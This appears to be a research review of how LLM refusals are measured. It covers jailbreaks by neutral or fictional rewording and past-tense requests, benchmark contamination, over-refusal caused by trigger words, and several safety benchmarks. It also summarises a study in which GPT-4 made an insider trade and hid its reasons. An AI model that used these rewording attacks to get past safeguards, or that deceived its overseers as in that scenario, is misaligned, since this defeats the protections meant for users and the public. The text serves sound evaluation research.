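The researchers combined neutral wording with fictional settings, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. Fiction and role-play are familiar jailbreak methods on their own. Separating the two effects would require testing neutral wording in a real setting and the original wording in a fictional one.

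The reworded requests also imply their harmful purpose instead of stating it. A model receives only what looks like a question about a game, while the judge also receives a description of the original purpose, written by GPT-4o. Some of the answers counted as harmful may therefore be reasonable replies to what the user literally asked, even if the information could be misused.

GPT-5.1 judged all the answers, but for the original requests it rated only how unsafe an answer was. For the reworded ones, it rated how unsafe the answer was in relation to the original purpose, and separately whether somebody could apply the details in the real world with reasonable adjustments. An answer to a reworded request had to meet both criteria to count as a success. The second criterion could only lower the ASR, and had little effect because on average at least 98% of the unsafe answers met it. The different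 safety instructions could have shifted the results in either direction.

GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, which is also a weakness. If it fails to detect that a rewrite has lost the harmful purpose, it may make the same mistake when it judges the answer.

To check the judge, GPT-5.1, three human experts rated 100 random answers. The judge agreed with the expert majority on 90% of the answers for safety and 94% for practicality. The experts agreed with one another less often, on 82% and 77%. These figures are less impressive because most answers fell into the same category. For example, if the experts had labelled 88 of the 100 answers unsafe, a judge that called every answer unsafe would have agreed with them 88% of the time. The researchers cite this imbalance as their reason for not reporting kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

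Still, judge errors on this scale can't explain the main result. Even if GPT-5.1 had wrongly counted the answer as harmful or practical in every disagreement, and the same error rates applied to all the reworded AdvBench requests, the ASR would fall by at most 16 points, to about 72%, which is far above 4%. However, the experts rated only the answers, so the check doesn't show whether a person would have recognised the rewritten requests as harmful.

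### The effect of single words

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed the rate by at most 2 points.

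Adding an unrelated harm word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. One of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, refused more often even when it could, in a separate chat, identify the added word as out of place. The word had no role in the request, so its effect can't have come from a change in what the user wanted.

These effects are much smaller than the increases of 69 to 85 points that Golchin and Wetter found. That is not surprising, because Golchin and Wetter changed the setting and several expressions at once, and used different models and requests. The single-word experiments show that wording affects refusals, but not how much of the larger effect is due to wording.

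The role of fiction is even less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a single word suggesting fiction to a prompt had no clear effect on Qwen3.5-4B, while words for a writing style, such as "whimsical", reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 19 points. A complete fictional scenario is a much stronger signal than one word, so it could still have a large effect.

There is also evidence that wording matters less. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) compared AdvBench requests with and without words from a fixed list of alarming terms. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused every request in both groups. SmolLM2 refused 66% of the requests with alarming words and 59% of those without. If SmolLM2 was given 120 requests of each kind, as Qwen was, that gap is about one standard error and could be due to chance.

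Kwon concludes that the models respond mainly to harm, and that wording has a smaller effect. For example, Qwen refused 59% of XSTest's safe prompts that sound alarming, but only 8% of ordinary harmless instructions.

Differences in how clear the requests were may explain why the studies' results differ. An AdvBench request without any of the listed words usually still states its purpose bluntly, so a model has plenty of other reasons to refuse. Zhang and colleagues used harmless prompts that looked suspicious, so one word could plausibly change the response. Golchin and Wetter removed every open sign of harm they could, including blunt statements of purpose. Their experiment therefore shows that models depend on harmful requests being explicit, which is a broader weakness than depending on particular words.

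### Requests in the past tense

The earlier paper *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested a much simpler rewording. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench into questions about the past. A request such as "Explain how to sneak a cat into a hotel that bans pets" would become "How did people sneak cats into hotels that banned pets?" This rewording needs no fictional setting and can leave alarming words in place.

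Each request got up to 20 attempts, each with a new rewording, and counted as a success if any attempt worked. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the rates were lower, at 65% and 25%. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained against adversarial strings, rose from 23% to 98% with the GPT-4 judge.

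Repeated attempts can make a small weakness look large. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have about a 56% chance of at least one success, so a rate near 4% could explain Claude's 53%. GPT-4o's weakness was more serious, because a single attempt worked on 57% of the requests. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would almost always include a success. The actual figure was 88%, which suggests that GPT-4o consistently refused some requests however GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded them.

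For most models, the attack worked on nearly all requests about hacking and fraud, but less often on those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on the last three topics contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. They did not test this explanation by changing the words, but it fits the later single-word experiments.

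### Past-tense requests to newer models

The models in that study are now old, but several researchers have repeated the test. Hajizadeh (2026), in *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)*, tried one past-tense rewording of each of 50 AdvBench requests on GPT-4o. Of these, 20% got harmful answers, compared with none of the direct requests. This is well below the earlier 57%, but the requests were different and two judges had to agree that an answer was harmful.

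In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) reworded 100 requests from another public dataset in the past tense and tested them on 11 models, most of them newer. The attack success rate (ASR) was 45% for GPT-5, 61% for OpenAI's o3 and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their judge counted an answer as a success if it contained any information that somebody could plausibly misuse, so some of these answers may have been ordinary historical explanations.

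For a third repeat, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 new requests about crimes and abuses in West Africa, such as local fraud schemes and tampering with electricity meters. They put each request into several time frames, in both English and Hausa, a language widely spoken in Nigeria. The table gives the share of safe answers in English.

| Model | Present tense | Past tense | Future tense |
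|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7% | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.0% | 15.0% | 56.7% |

Across both languages, 40.0% of answers were safe when the requests were in the present tense, 15.6% in the past and 57.2% in the future. The present-tense figures may be low partly because the judge was strict and the requests included milder misconduct such as cheating in exams. That doesn't explain the difference between tenses, since the same 60 requests were used in each, although a question about how people used to cheat is easier to justify than a request for help with cheating now.

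The future-tense result differs from the 2024 result, when rewording requests in the future tense raised GPT-4o's ASR from 1% to 61%. The past-tense weakness therefore seems more persistent, at least up to the late-2025 models, the newest in these three repeats. It is also not specific to the public datasets, because Said and Sani wrote their own requests.

### How training ties refusals to wording

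Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe that models answered past-tense requests mainly because their refusal training contained few such requests. To see whether adding more would help, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 JailbreakBench behaviours, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations. They tested the fine-tuned model on the other 50 behaviours.

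This training cut the attack success rate of past-tense requests from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the examples, and to zero when they made up 5%. Over-refusal on JailbreakBench's harmless requests rose from 3% before training to 6% with the 2% share of refusals, 22% with the 5% share, and 61% with a 30% share. The researchers expect more data to improve this trade-off.

The added examples clearly restored refusals of past-tense requests, including requests for behaviours that were not in the training data. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had reworded both halves of the dataset in the same way, so the result is weak evidence about other rewordings. A developer who added these examples could report an excellent past-tense score without fixing the more general problem.

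A model might learn the wording if a phrase is much more common in harmful training requests than in harmless ones. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and a phrase occurs in 20% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.001), or about 99.5%, of the requests containing the phrase end in a refusal. A model can reduce its loss by treating the phrase as a reason to refuse, even if the phrase has nothing to do with harm. If the phrase were equally common in the harmless requests, only half of the requests containing it would end in a refusal, and the model would have to rely on something else.

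*Refuse without Refusal* tests this idea directly. The researchers trained models on 256 harmful requests, but added a refusal statement only to the answers for requests containing one chosen keyword, such as "steal" or "money". They repeated this for five keywords. Each model then complied less often with harmless requests that contained its own keyword, while its responses to requests with the other keywords stayed largely the same. All the training requests were harmful, so the models had learned to associate refusals with the keyword.

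Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for harmless cues that a model has learned to associate with refusing. These include everyday phrases such as "Can you help me" and harmless activities mentioned in a harmful request. The researchers compared internal representations in a version of Llama 2 trained to refuse, and found that the harmless requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the harmless requests it answered.

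The same explanation suggests pairing the triggers with helpful answers as a remedy. Xue and colleagues did this in the Llama 3 experiment described at the start, replacing about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca with 248 harmless requests made from the triggers. The table gives the results of five further tests.

| Test | Measure | Before training | With Alpaca | With trigger-based requests |
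|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, ordinary chat requests | Over-refusal | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Database-query tasks | Over-refusal | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless requests | Over-refusal | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| OR-Bench, difficult harmless requests | Over-refusal | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests | ASR | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The much smaller set reduced over-refusal on every test but slightly raised the attack success rate. The researchers write that refusals fell below their original level, but every over-refusal rate in the table is still above that level. The harmless requests in JailbreakBench and OR-Bench are designed to look suspicious, and more than half of them were still refused.

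The results depended on how similar the harmless examples were to the triggers. When the researchers used versions that GPT-4o had rewritten more freely, over-refusal on Koala rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while the attack success rate (ASR) on Sorry-Bench fell from 8% to about 4%. The method also reduced over-refusal with reinforcement learning. Over-refusal on JailbreakBench was 18% with trigger-based requests, compared with 67% with Alpaca, but ASR on HEx-PHI was higher, at 9.7% compared with 0.3%.

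These experiments measure only over-refusal. Xue and colleagues did not remove the triggers from harmful requests, so they did not measure whether the same shortcut lets reworded harmful requests through. It is reasonable to infer that it does, and Golchin and Wetter's results are what you would expect if that inference is correct.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that developers' safety training and internal tests "likely" rely too much on the same kinds of cues as the public datasets. They point out that a method based only on public data worked on all ten models, whichever company made them, and that developers' own tests had found these models reasonably safe.

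But they did not inspect any training data, and the results have other possible explanations. Openly criminal language is a good sign of harm in ordinary text too, so a model could learn to rely on it without training on AdvBench or anything copied from it. Fictional settings might also weaken refusals in a model whose training requests were quite different from the benchmark's. The inference is easier to test on models with published training data, such as Tülu 3. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on the original safety prompts and another on versions without the triggering cues, then compare how often each refuses the reworded benchmark requests.

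## Results on independently written requests

Golchin and Wetter reworded benchmark requests but kept the underlying harmful acts. A more demanding test uses requests that other people wrote for another purpose, ideally after the developer had finished collecting training data. Refusal rates fall steeply on some of these sets, but current models refuse almost everything on others. Most published comparisons change several things at once, so familiarity with the benchmark requests may explain only part of any fall.

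### What a clean comparison needs

Suppose a model refuses 95% of the requests in an old public set and 70% of those in a new one. Familiarity with the old set is a convincing explanation only if the two tests are alike in other ways:

- Both tests use the same version of the model, with the same settings.
- The same judge labels the answers.
- The requests cover the same kinds of harm in similar proportions, because models refuse some kinds much more reliably than others.
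- The requests are equally direct, since people write jailbreaks to be harder to refuse than plain requests.
- The requests are equally difficult in other respects, such as how obvious the harm is.

Difficulty is the hardest of these to match, because the only way to measure it is to see how models respond. One solution is to test the same model before and after safety training, on both sets, and compare the proportional falls in attack success rate (ASR):

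carry-over = (proportional fall on the new set) / (proportional fall on the familiar set)

A carry-over of 1 means that training helped equally on the source set and the independent set. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' experiments, STAR-1 training cut ASR by 55% on WildJailbreak, one of STAR-1's sources, and by 39% on the independent Fortress set, a carry-over of about 0.7. Their own method, SInternal, had a carry-over of 0.8. The untrained models had nearly the same ASR on both sets, so a difference in difficulty is less likely to explain the gap here than in most comparisons, although the two sets use different styles of jailbreak.

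A comparison also needs enough requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To reliably detect a fall from 95% to 90%, the evaluator would need about 430 independent requests in each set. With 179 in each set, the evaluator could reliably detect only a fall of about 8.5 points or more.

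### Fortress

A team at the data company Scale AI built Fortress, a set of 500 single-message jailbreaks about national security and public safety (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, *FORTRESS*, 2025). Between 24 March and 18 April 2025, experienced red teamers tried out different tactics on leading models and then wrote the prompts, which other experts reviewed. The set has 180 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 132 about political violence and terrorism, and 188 about crime and fraud. The red teamers also wrote a harmless counterpart to each prompt, such as a question about the history of a famous robbery.

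Each harmful prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain. Three language models act as judges and answer every question, and their answers matched human labels about 89% of the time. An answer's harm score is the percentage of questions that get a majority "yes". The average over all the prompts is the model's risk score, from 0 to 100. This differs from an ASR because a model could score 50 either by fully answering half the prompts and refusing the rest, or by giving half of the harmful details every time.

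Knight and colleagues tested 26 models. The prompts were written so recently that most of the models are very unlikely to have trained on them. The average risk score was 42. The table lists the scores of five models alongside results on older public prompts from studies discussed earlier.

| Model | Older test | Failure rate on older test | Fortress risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | JailbreakBench, direct requests | 0% | 14.1 |
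| GPT-4o | JailbreakBench, direct requests | 1% | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Tülu 3's six safety tests | 13.2% | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Tülu 3's six safety tests | 23.5% | 47.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Tülu 3's six safety tests | 13.0% | 60.6 |

For the Tülu 3 tests, the failure rate is 100 minus the average score, which also includes credit for answering some harmless prompts.

All five models did worse on Fortress, but none of these comparisons is like for like. The results for Claude and GPT-4o compare direct requests with jailbreaks. OpenAI also released several versions of GPT-4o, so the two studies may have used different ones. The Tülu 3 tests include jailbreaks, but they cover a wider range of harms than Fortress, and their judge checked only whether the model refused.

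Llama 3.1 70B allows a somewhat closer comparison. It failed to refuse 20% of the prompts in Do-Anything-Now and 29% of those in JailbreakTrigger, both of which consist of jailbreaks. Its Fortress risk score was 47. The older jailbreaks had been public for longer, so Meta may have trained the model on them, but the Fortress prompts may also be more effective.

The red teamers could see which tactics worked before they wrote the final prompts, so Fortress is probably harder than a random sample of jailbreaks. To avoid penalising one company, they divided their work about equally among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers. They did not practise on DeepSeek R1, Mixtral or the three open models in the table. These five scored 54 on average, so the prompts also work on models outside the practice set.

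The harmless counterparts help to explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low risk score, since it also refused 21.8% of them. DeepSeek R1 had the highest risk score, 78, and refused only three of the 500 harmless prompts. (The paper's abstract gives its over-refusal rate as 0.06%, but the results for each topic add up to 0.6%.)

The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Fortress* page includes much newer models and uses more than 1,010 prompts, about half of them private. Risk scores are 13.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 15.6 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 47.2 for GPT-4o. Developers could have trained these newer models on the 500 public prompts. But even if Kimi gave no harmful details for any of them, its average on the private prompts would be at most about 37 (18.65 / 0.505), and GPT-6.2 Astra's would be at most about 27. So memorising the public prompts can't explain all of the improvement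 since GPT-4o.

Training on the public half could still help with the private half because both come from the same project. Scale AI also gives a prompt a harm score of zero if the provider's filter blocks it, so some low scores may be due to filters rather than refusals.

### ClearHarm

New requests are not always harder to refuse. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-testing nonprofit FAR.AI, presents 179 direct requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. The researchers think older sets contain too many requests that a developer might reasonably allow, such as those for medical advice or extreme political arguments.

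Hollinsworth and colleagues also object to dual-use requests. One StrongREJECT prompt is a request for a program that posts hate speech on social media. Without the word "hate", the request would be acceptable, but the answer would still help someone spread hate speech. An attack that rewords such prompts can look very effective even though the model has given only information it would give anyone. They therefore wanted requests that have no legitimate use and that a model should refuse in any wording.

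The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest categories of requests, chose five, and asked it for examples in a consistent mix of grammatical forms. The requests weren't taken from AdvBench or HarmBench, but Claude may have seen those older datasets in training and produced something similar, so the requests are independent of them only in a limited sense.

The ClearHarm announcement doesn't report scores for individual models. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that attacks got harmful answers less often on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT, Do-Not-Answer and SORRY-Bench. If a model refused ClearHarm requests more often than requests from those older sets, the most likely reason would be that ClearHarm's requests are more obviously harmful. The model could still be familiar with the older sets.

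Gupta and colleagues trained two Llama models on difficult WildJailbreak prompts and tested them on both WildJailbreak and ClearHarm. Because ClearHarm's requests are direct while WildJailbreak's are disguised, the change in each score during training is more informative than the gap between the two scores. For the 3B model, the attack success rate fell by 95% on WildJailbreak and by 100% on ClearHarm, so the carry-over was slightly above 1.

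After training, the 3B model also refused 55.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The version also trained on harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused only 19.0% of the ordinary ones and still complied with no ClearHarm requests, so the good ClearHarm result did not depend on refusing about half of ordinary harmless prompts. Plainly harmful requests are probably the easiest to learn to refuse, so a carry-over of 1 is less impressive on ClearHarm than it would be on Fortress.

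In one control experiment, after the 3B model was trained only on harmless prompts, its ASR fell from 20.1% to 15.7% on WildJailbreak but doubled on ClearHarm. Testing only on WildJailbreak would have made the model look safer, which is why a test from another source is useful.

Some of the ClearHarm rates, such as 0.1%, are too low to come from 179 answers. The researchers presumably scored repeats or variants of the prompts, which would add less information than the same number of new requests.

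### Near-perfect refusal of direct requests

The latest large models refuse almost all direct requests about weapons. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of the open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, which concerned chemical, biological and cyber attacks among other threats, but attacks on its safeguards overcame its refusals.

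It is unclear who wrote these requests, so the result can't be counted as a test on unfamiliar prompts. FAR.AI's own ClearHarm set is an obvious candidate, as it covers many of the same threats and had been public for more than 16 months by then. But a single pass through ClearHarm's 179 prompts could not have produced a rate of 0.3%, which requires at least 286 answers.

Six months earlier, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. They don't report how many requests they used or where the requests came from.

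Kimi's 0.3% is far below its Fortress risk score of 18.7. The two numbers measure different things, but most of the gap probably comes from how directly the prompts ask, because every harmful Fortress prompt is a jailbreak. Someone who compared Kimi's AdvBench refusals with its Fortress score would find a similar gap and could easily mistake it for overfitting to AdvBench.

### Reports of large falls

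Other tests have found much lower refusal rates, even on requests about dangerous science. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports results for SOSBench, a set of harmful requests about scientific hazards. Only 30% of the models refused more than 80% of the chemistry requests, and only 15% refused that share of the biology requests. About a third refused fewer than 20% of the biology requests.

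These results cover many models, while each FAR.AI test covered one, and the requests may also differ in how openly they state a harmful purpose. So the low rates don't contradict the results for Kimi and DeepSeek, but they do mean that a near-perfect score on one set of chemical and biological requests is a poor predictor of scores on another.

Failure First, a small testing project, checked whether models had overfitted to AdvBench by comparing 30 AdvBench prompts with prompts created in March 2026 and kept in a private repository. Arcee AI's Trinity-large-preview refused 19 of the 30 AdvBench prompts (63%) but only 7 of 59 new ones (12%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 46% to 78% and 6% to 23%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

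But the new prompts also differed in kind from those in AdvBench, which are direct requests. The new set had six types of scenario, including tasks whose steps look harmless one at a time and conversations with mounting pressure. Some involved robots or several AI agents working together. Refusals were identified by a simple automatic labelling method rather than by a language model or a person, and this method may have missed harm hidden in a technical answer.

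Trinity scored 63% on AdvBench, which is a reason to doubt that it had overfitted to the dataset. A model that had memorised AdvBench should have scored much higher. Most models refuse nearly all of its requests, and Qwen3 8B refused 57 of 60 in the same project.

The project found the opposite for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, which complied with 43.3% of AdvBench prompts but none of 15 new ones from a different, smaller set. With only 15 prompts, the true compliance rate could be as high as 20%, still well below 43%. Failure First calls its test for overfitting inconclusive and recommends new prompts as direct as AdvBench's, about harms the public benchmarks don't cover.

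Safety classifiers can have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen text for a chat model. It reports a 57.2% fall in performance on new prompts that did not come from public benchmarks, and suggests contamination as a possible cause. The new prompts could also have been harder, and a classifier's errors don't translate directly into a chat model's refusal rate. But many studies use such classifiers as judges, and these may also be less reliable on unfamiliar prompts.

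### Training with and without the test's source

The most direct way to measure familiarity is to train otherwise identical models with and without prompts from the test's source. Preeti and colleagues came close to this with XSTest. Including the unsafe XSTest prompts in a small training set raised the refusal rate on those prompts from 20.5% to 100%. Removing the "XSTest-train" prompts from a much more varied set lowered the rate only from 100% to 89%.

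Including the test's source therefore made a difference of about 80 points in one case and 11 in the other. Familiarity with the test seems to matter much less when other sources provide good coverage. Both figures probably exaggerate the effect of a shared source, because the added training data apparently included the test prompts themselves.

A better experiment would use two sources, A and B, and train one model on each. Each model would then take held-out tests from both sources. If R_AB is the refusal rate of the model trained on A and tested on B, the average advantage of a familiar source is

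H = ½ × [(R_AA − R_BA) + (R_BB − R_AB)]

Each pair of rates comes from the same test, so a difference in difficulty between the tests cancels out. An advantage that one training set has equally on both tests also cancels out.

The experiment by Jiang, Rao and colleagues roughly fits this design, because it compared training on WildJailbreak with training on older safety data that included Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks. On the WildJailbreak test, the model trained on WildJailbreak had an ASR 66 points lower than the other model's. On the Do-Anything-Now test, the model trained on the older data had an ASR 13 points higher, even though it had trained on jailbreaks from that source. H is therefore (66 − 13) / 2, or about 26 points.

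That figure is only a rough guide. WildJailbreak training also led by 63 points on HarmBench, which was not the main source of either training set, and by 23 points on JailbreakTrigger. The benefit of the better data varied widely between tests, so it doesn't cancel out as the formula requires. A reliable estimate would require two training sets of similar quality and size, with answers from the same model.

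Tests on independently written requests would also have to measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses almost everything will have a low attack success rate on any new set. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses a suitable combination of tests: WildJailbreak, Fortress and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. If a model does well on all four, its results are unlikely to come from familiarity with a single source of prompts or from refusing everything suspicious.

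### A published scenario that some models fail more often

Familiar prompts may also lower a safety score. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, by the research foundation Aithos, examines an insider-trading scenario that other researchers published in November 2023. In the original experiment, GPT-4 often traded on inside information and then hid its reasons. Aithos wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. It gave each model every prompt 100 times and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

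Claude Sonnet 4 never traded illegally, whatever the wording. Qwen 3 did so in about 31% of runs with the published text, but almost never in the much shorter or much longer variants. Llama 3.3 did so in over 85% of runs with the published text and almost never in the much shorter variants. The report is inconsistent about Llama's results on the much longer variants, describing near-perfect refusal in one place and high failure rates in another.

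Testing these two newer models only on the published text would underestimate how often they behave correctly across all the variants. Aithos suggests that the models had seen the scenario in training and become more likely to fail on it. This could happen if the training data described GPT-4 making the illegal trade, since a language model learns to continue text in familiar ways. Safety training is different because it pairs a harmful request with a refusal.

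The experiment doesn't establish that exposure caused the failures. Qwen 3 failed about as often on variants of similar length as on the published text, so it was not reacting to the exact words. Several older models, including Claude 3 Haiku, also failed most often on or near the published version. Aithos accepts that some of these models had finished training before the scenario came out, and suggests that the scenario's length and structure happen to produce the behaviour effectively.

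Selection may explain the pattern for the newer models too. Researchers publish a scenario because it makes a model misbehave, and a substantial rewrite is likely to lose some of what made it work. Aithos could separate selection from exposure by comparing the published scenario with equally effective unpublished ones, or by training two copies of an open model, one with the published text and one without.

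## Test prompts kept out of public training data

Some organisations publish part of a set of test prompts and keep the rest hidden. If a model does better on the published prompts than on similar hidden ones, it has probably trained on the published ones. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an example from programming, where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a competition site but none of ten recent ones. The gap between published and hidden prompts is likely to be smaller in a refusal test, because learning to refuse the published prompts also helps a model refuse the hidden ones.

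### How AILuminate divides its prompts

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics. Its English version has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. Developers can use 12,000 practice prompts to look for problems in their models. MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official prompts confidential and uses them for grading.

As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues explain in *AILUMINATE* (2025), MLCommons considered more than 25 possible suppliers and hired three, each of which wrote about a third of the prompts. Their contracts bar them from licensing these prompts to anyone else. The prompts had to be new, although suppliers could write several variants of a new "seed" prompt. Some prompts imitate users who ask plainly, and others imitate users who know a little about getting past safeguards, for example by claiming to be safety researchers.

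MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool. It also keeps more prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set and use to watch for overfitting.

MLCommons lists "12,000 public practice prompts" on its website, but according to Ghosh and colleagues, only 10% of them are openly available and developers have to request the rest. About 1,200 prompts could therefore end up in a training set by accident, while the others would usually be included only if a developer had requested them.

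### What the two scores could reveal

Because of the random draw, the practice and official sets should be about equally difficult and cover the same topics. Few of the comparisons between older and newer tests meet that condition. The sets are also large. If a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of the prompts in each, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/12,000 + 1/12,000)) ≈ 0.0028

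A gap of more than about 0.6 percentage points would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance. For a single hazard category, with 1,000 prompts in each set, the threshold is about 1.9 points. Both thresholds assume that the prompts are independent, and would be higher if some were variants of the same seed.

Variants could also hide overfitting, as near-duplicates do when AdvBench is split at random. If a supplier wrote five variants of one seed and one became an official prompt, there would be about a 94% chance that the practice set contained another. Ghosh and colleagues describe a random draw but no rule for keeping variants together.

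The judge could also create a gap between practice and official scores. MLCommons trained its judge partly on answers to practice prompts, so the judge may label those answers more accurately than answers to official prompts. It also tends to label safe answers as unsafe. If the judge makes that mistake more often on the official set, a model will appear to have overfitted to the practice set even if it has never seen a practice prompt.

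Outsiders can't make the comparison because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing practice results and let developers share them only internally. The guidelines also prohibit comparing official results with those of any other benchmark, so a developer may not present a score on AILuminate's hidden prompts next to a score on HarmBench's public ones.

The official grades are also too coarse to show moderate overfitting. A model gets the top grade if it answers at most 0.1% of prompts unsafely. Every other grade depends on the ratio of the model's unsafe rate to that of a reference system, and "Good" covers ratios from 0.5 to 1.5. If the reference system's rate were 4%, a model with 2.1% unsafe answers and one with 5.9% would both get "Good".

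The leaderboard for Fortress, the prompt set by Knight and colleagues, combines public and private prompts into one score, so it can't show whether models perform differently on the two.

### Direct and attacked forms of the same prompt

MLCommons has itself published some results on practice prompts. In October 2026 it released a benchmark that gives a model each harmful request directly and then as a jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 seed prompts, 24 from each of 11 hazard categories, using 11 attacks. The "resilience gap" is the difference between the rates of unsafe responses to the direct and jailbroken requests.

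| Hazard category | Unsafe answers, direct | Unsafe answers, attacked | Resilience gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.2 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.6 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.1 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.6 |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.6 |

With eight models and 24 prompts per category, each direct rate comes from only 192 answers. For violent crimes, three of those answers were unsafe.

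The direct rates don't estimate the missing results for the whole practice set, because the researchers chose the prompts by how models had responded to them. They gave the practice prompts to 12 models and kept those that got an unsafe answer from at least two. From these they shortlisted the 75 in each category that the most models had answered safely, and two reviewers picked the final 24.

The resilience gap could also be misleading if a model has been trained on the practice prompts. In an example with invented numbers, such training cuts a model's unsafe rate from 11% to 2% on direct prompts and from 19% to 15% on attacked ones. The model improves on both, but its resilience gap grows from 8 points to 13, which makes it look more vulnerable. Readers therefore need both rates as well as the gap.

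Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to attacked prompts than to direct ones. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average of about zero for the five larger ones. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may not have understood the disguised request, or may have recognised the form of the jailbreak and refused for that reason. R2D2 seemed to recognise the jailbreak when it refused more requests after an attacker added a GCG string.

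Errors by the judge are another possible explanation. Among answers that people had also labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. If they did, the reported unsafe rate would be at least 37.9%, but it was 18.65% even under attack. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most, and the judge's accuracy on the full benchmark is unknown.

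Maple and colleagues keep the attacks and the attacked prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. They plan to take future seeds from the official set, which would make it harder for a model to do well just because the requests are familiar.

### Hiding prompts from the developer

Test prompts kept off the internet can still reach the company whose model is being tested. Evaluators normally send prompts to a proprietary model through the company's servers, where the company could record them. Evaluators can avoid this with open-weight models by running them on their own computers, which is one reason MLCommons limited the jailbreak benchmark to such models.

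Google and several partners tried out a technical solution for a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how they ran the test inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it:

1. The developer and the evaluator each check a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave.
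2. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted.
3. Both sides approve the code that will run.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they have agreed on.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, used AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

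The protection was incomplete because the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code and relied on a Google service to verify the signed fingerprint. Trask and colleagues don't report any scores, so the trial doesn't show whether the model does worse on prompts that its developer can't have seen. MLCommons could test this by also running the practice prompts on the same model and comparing the scores.

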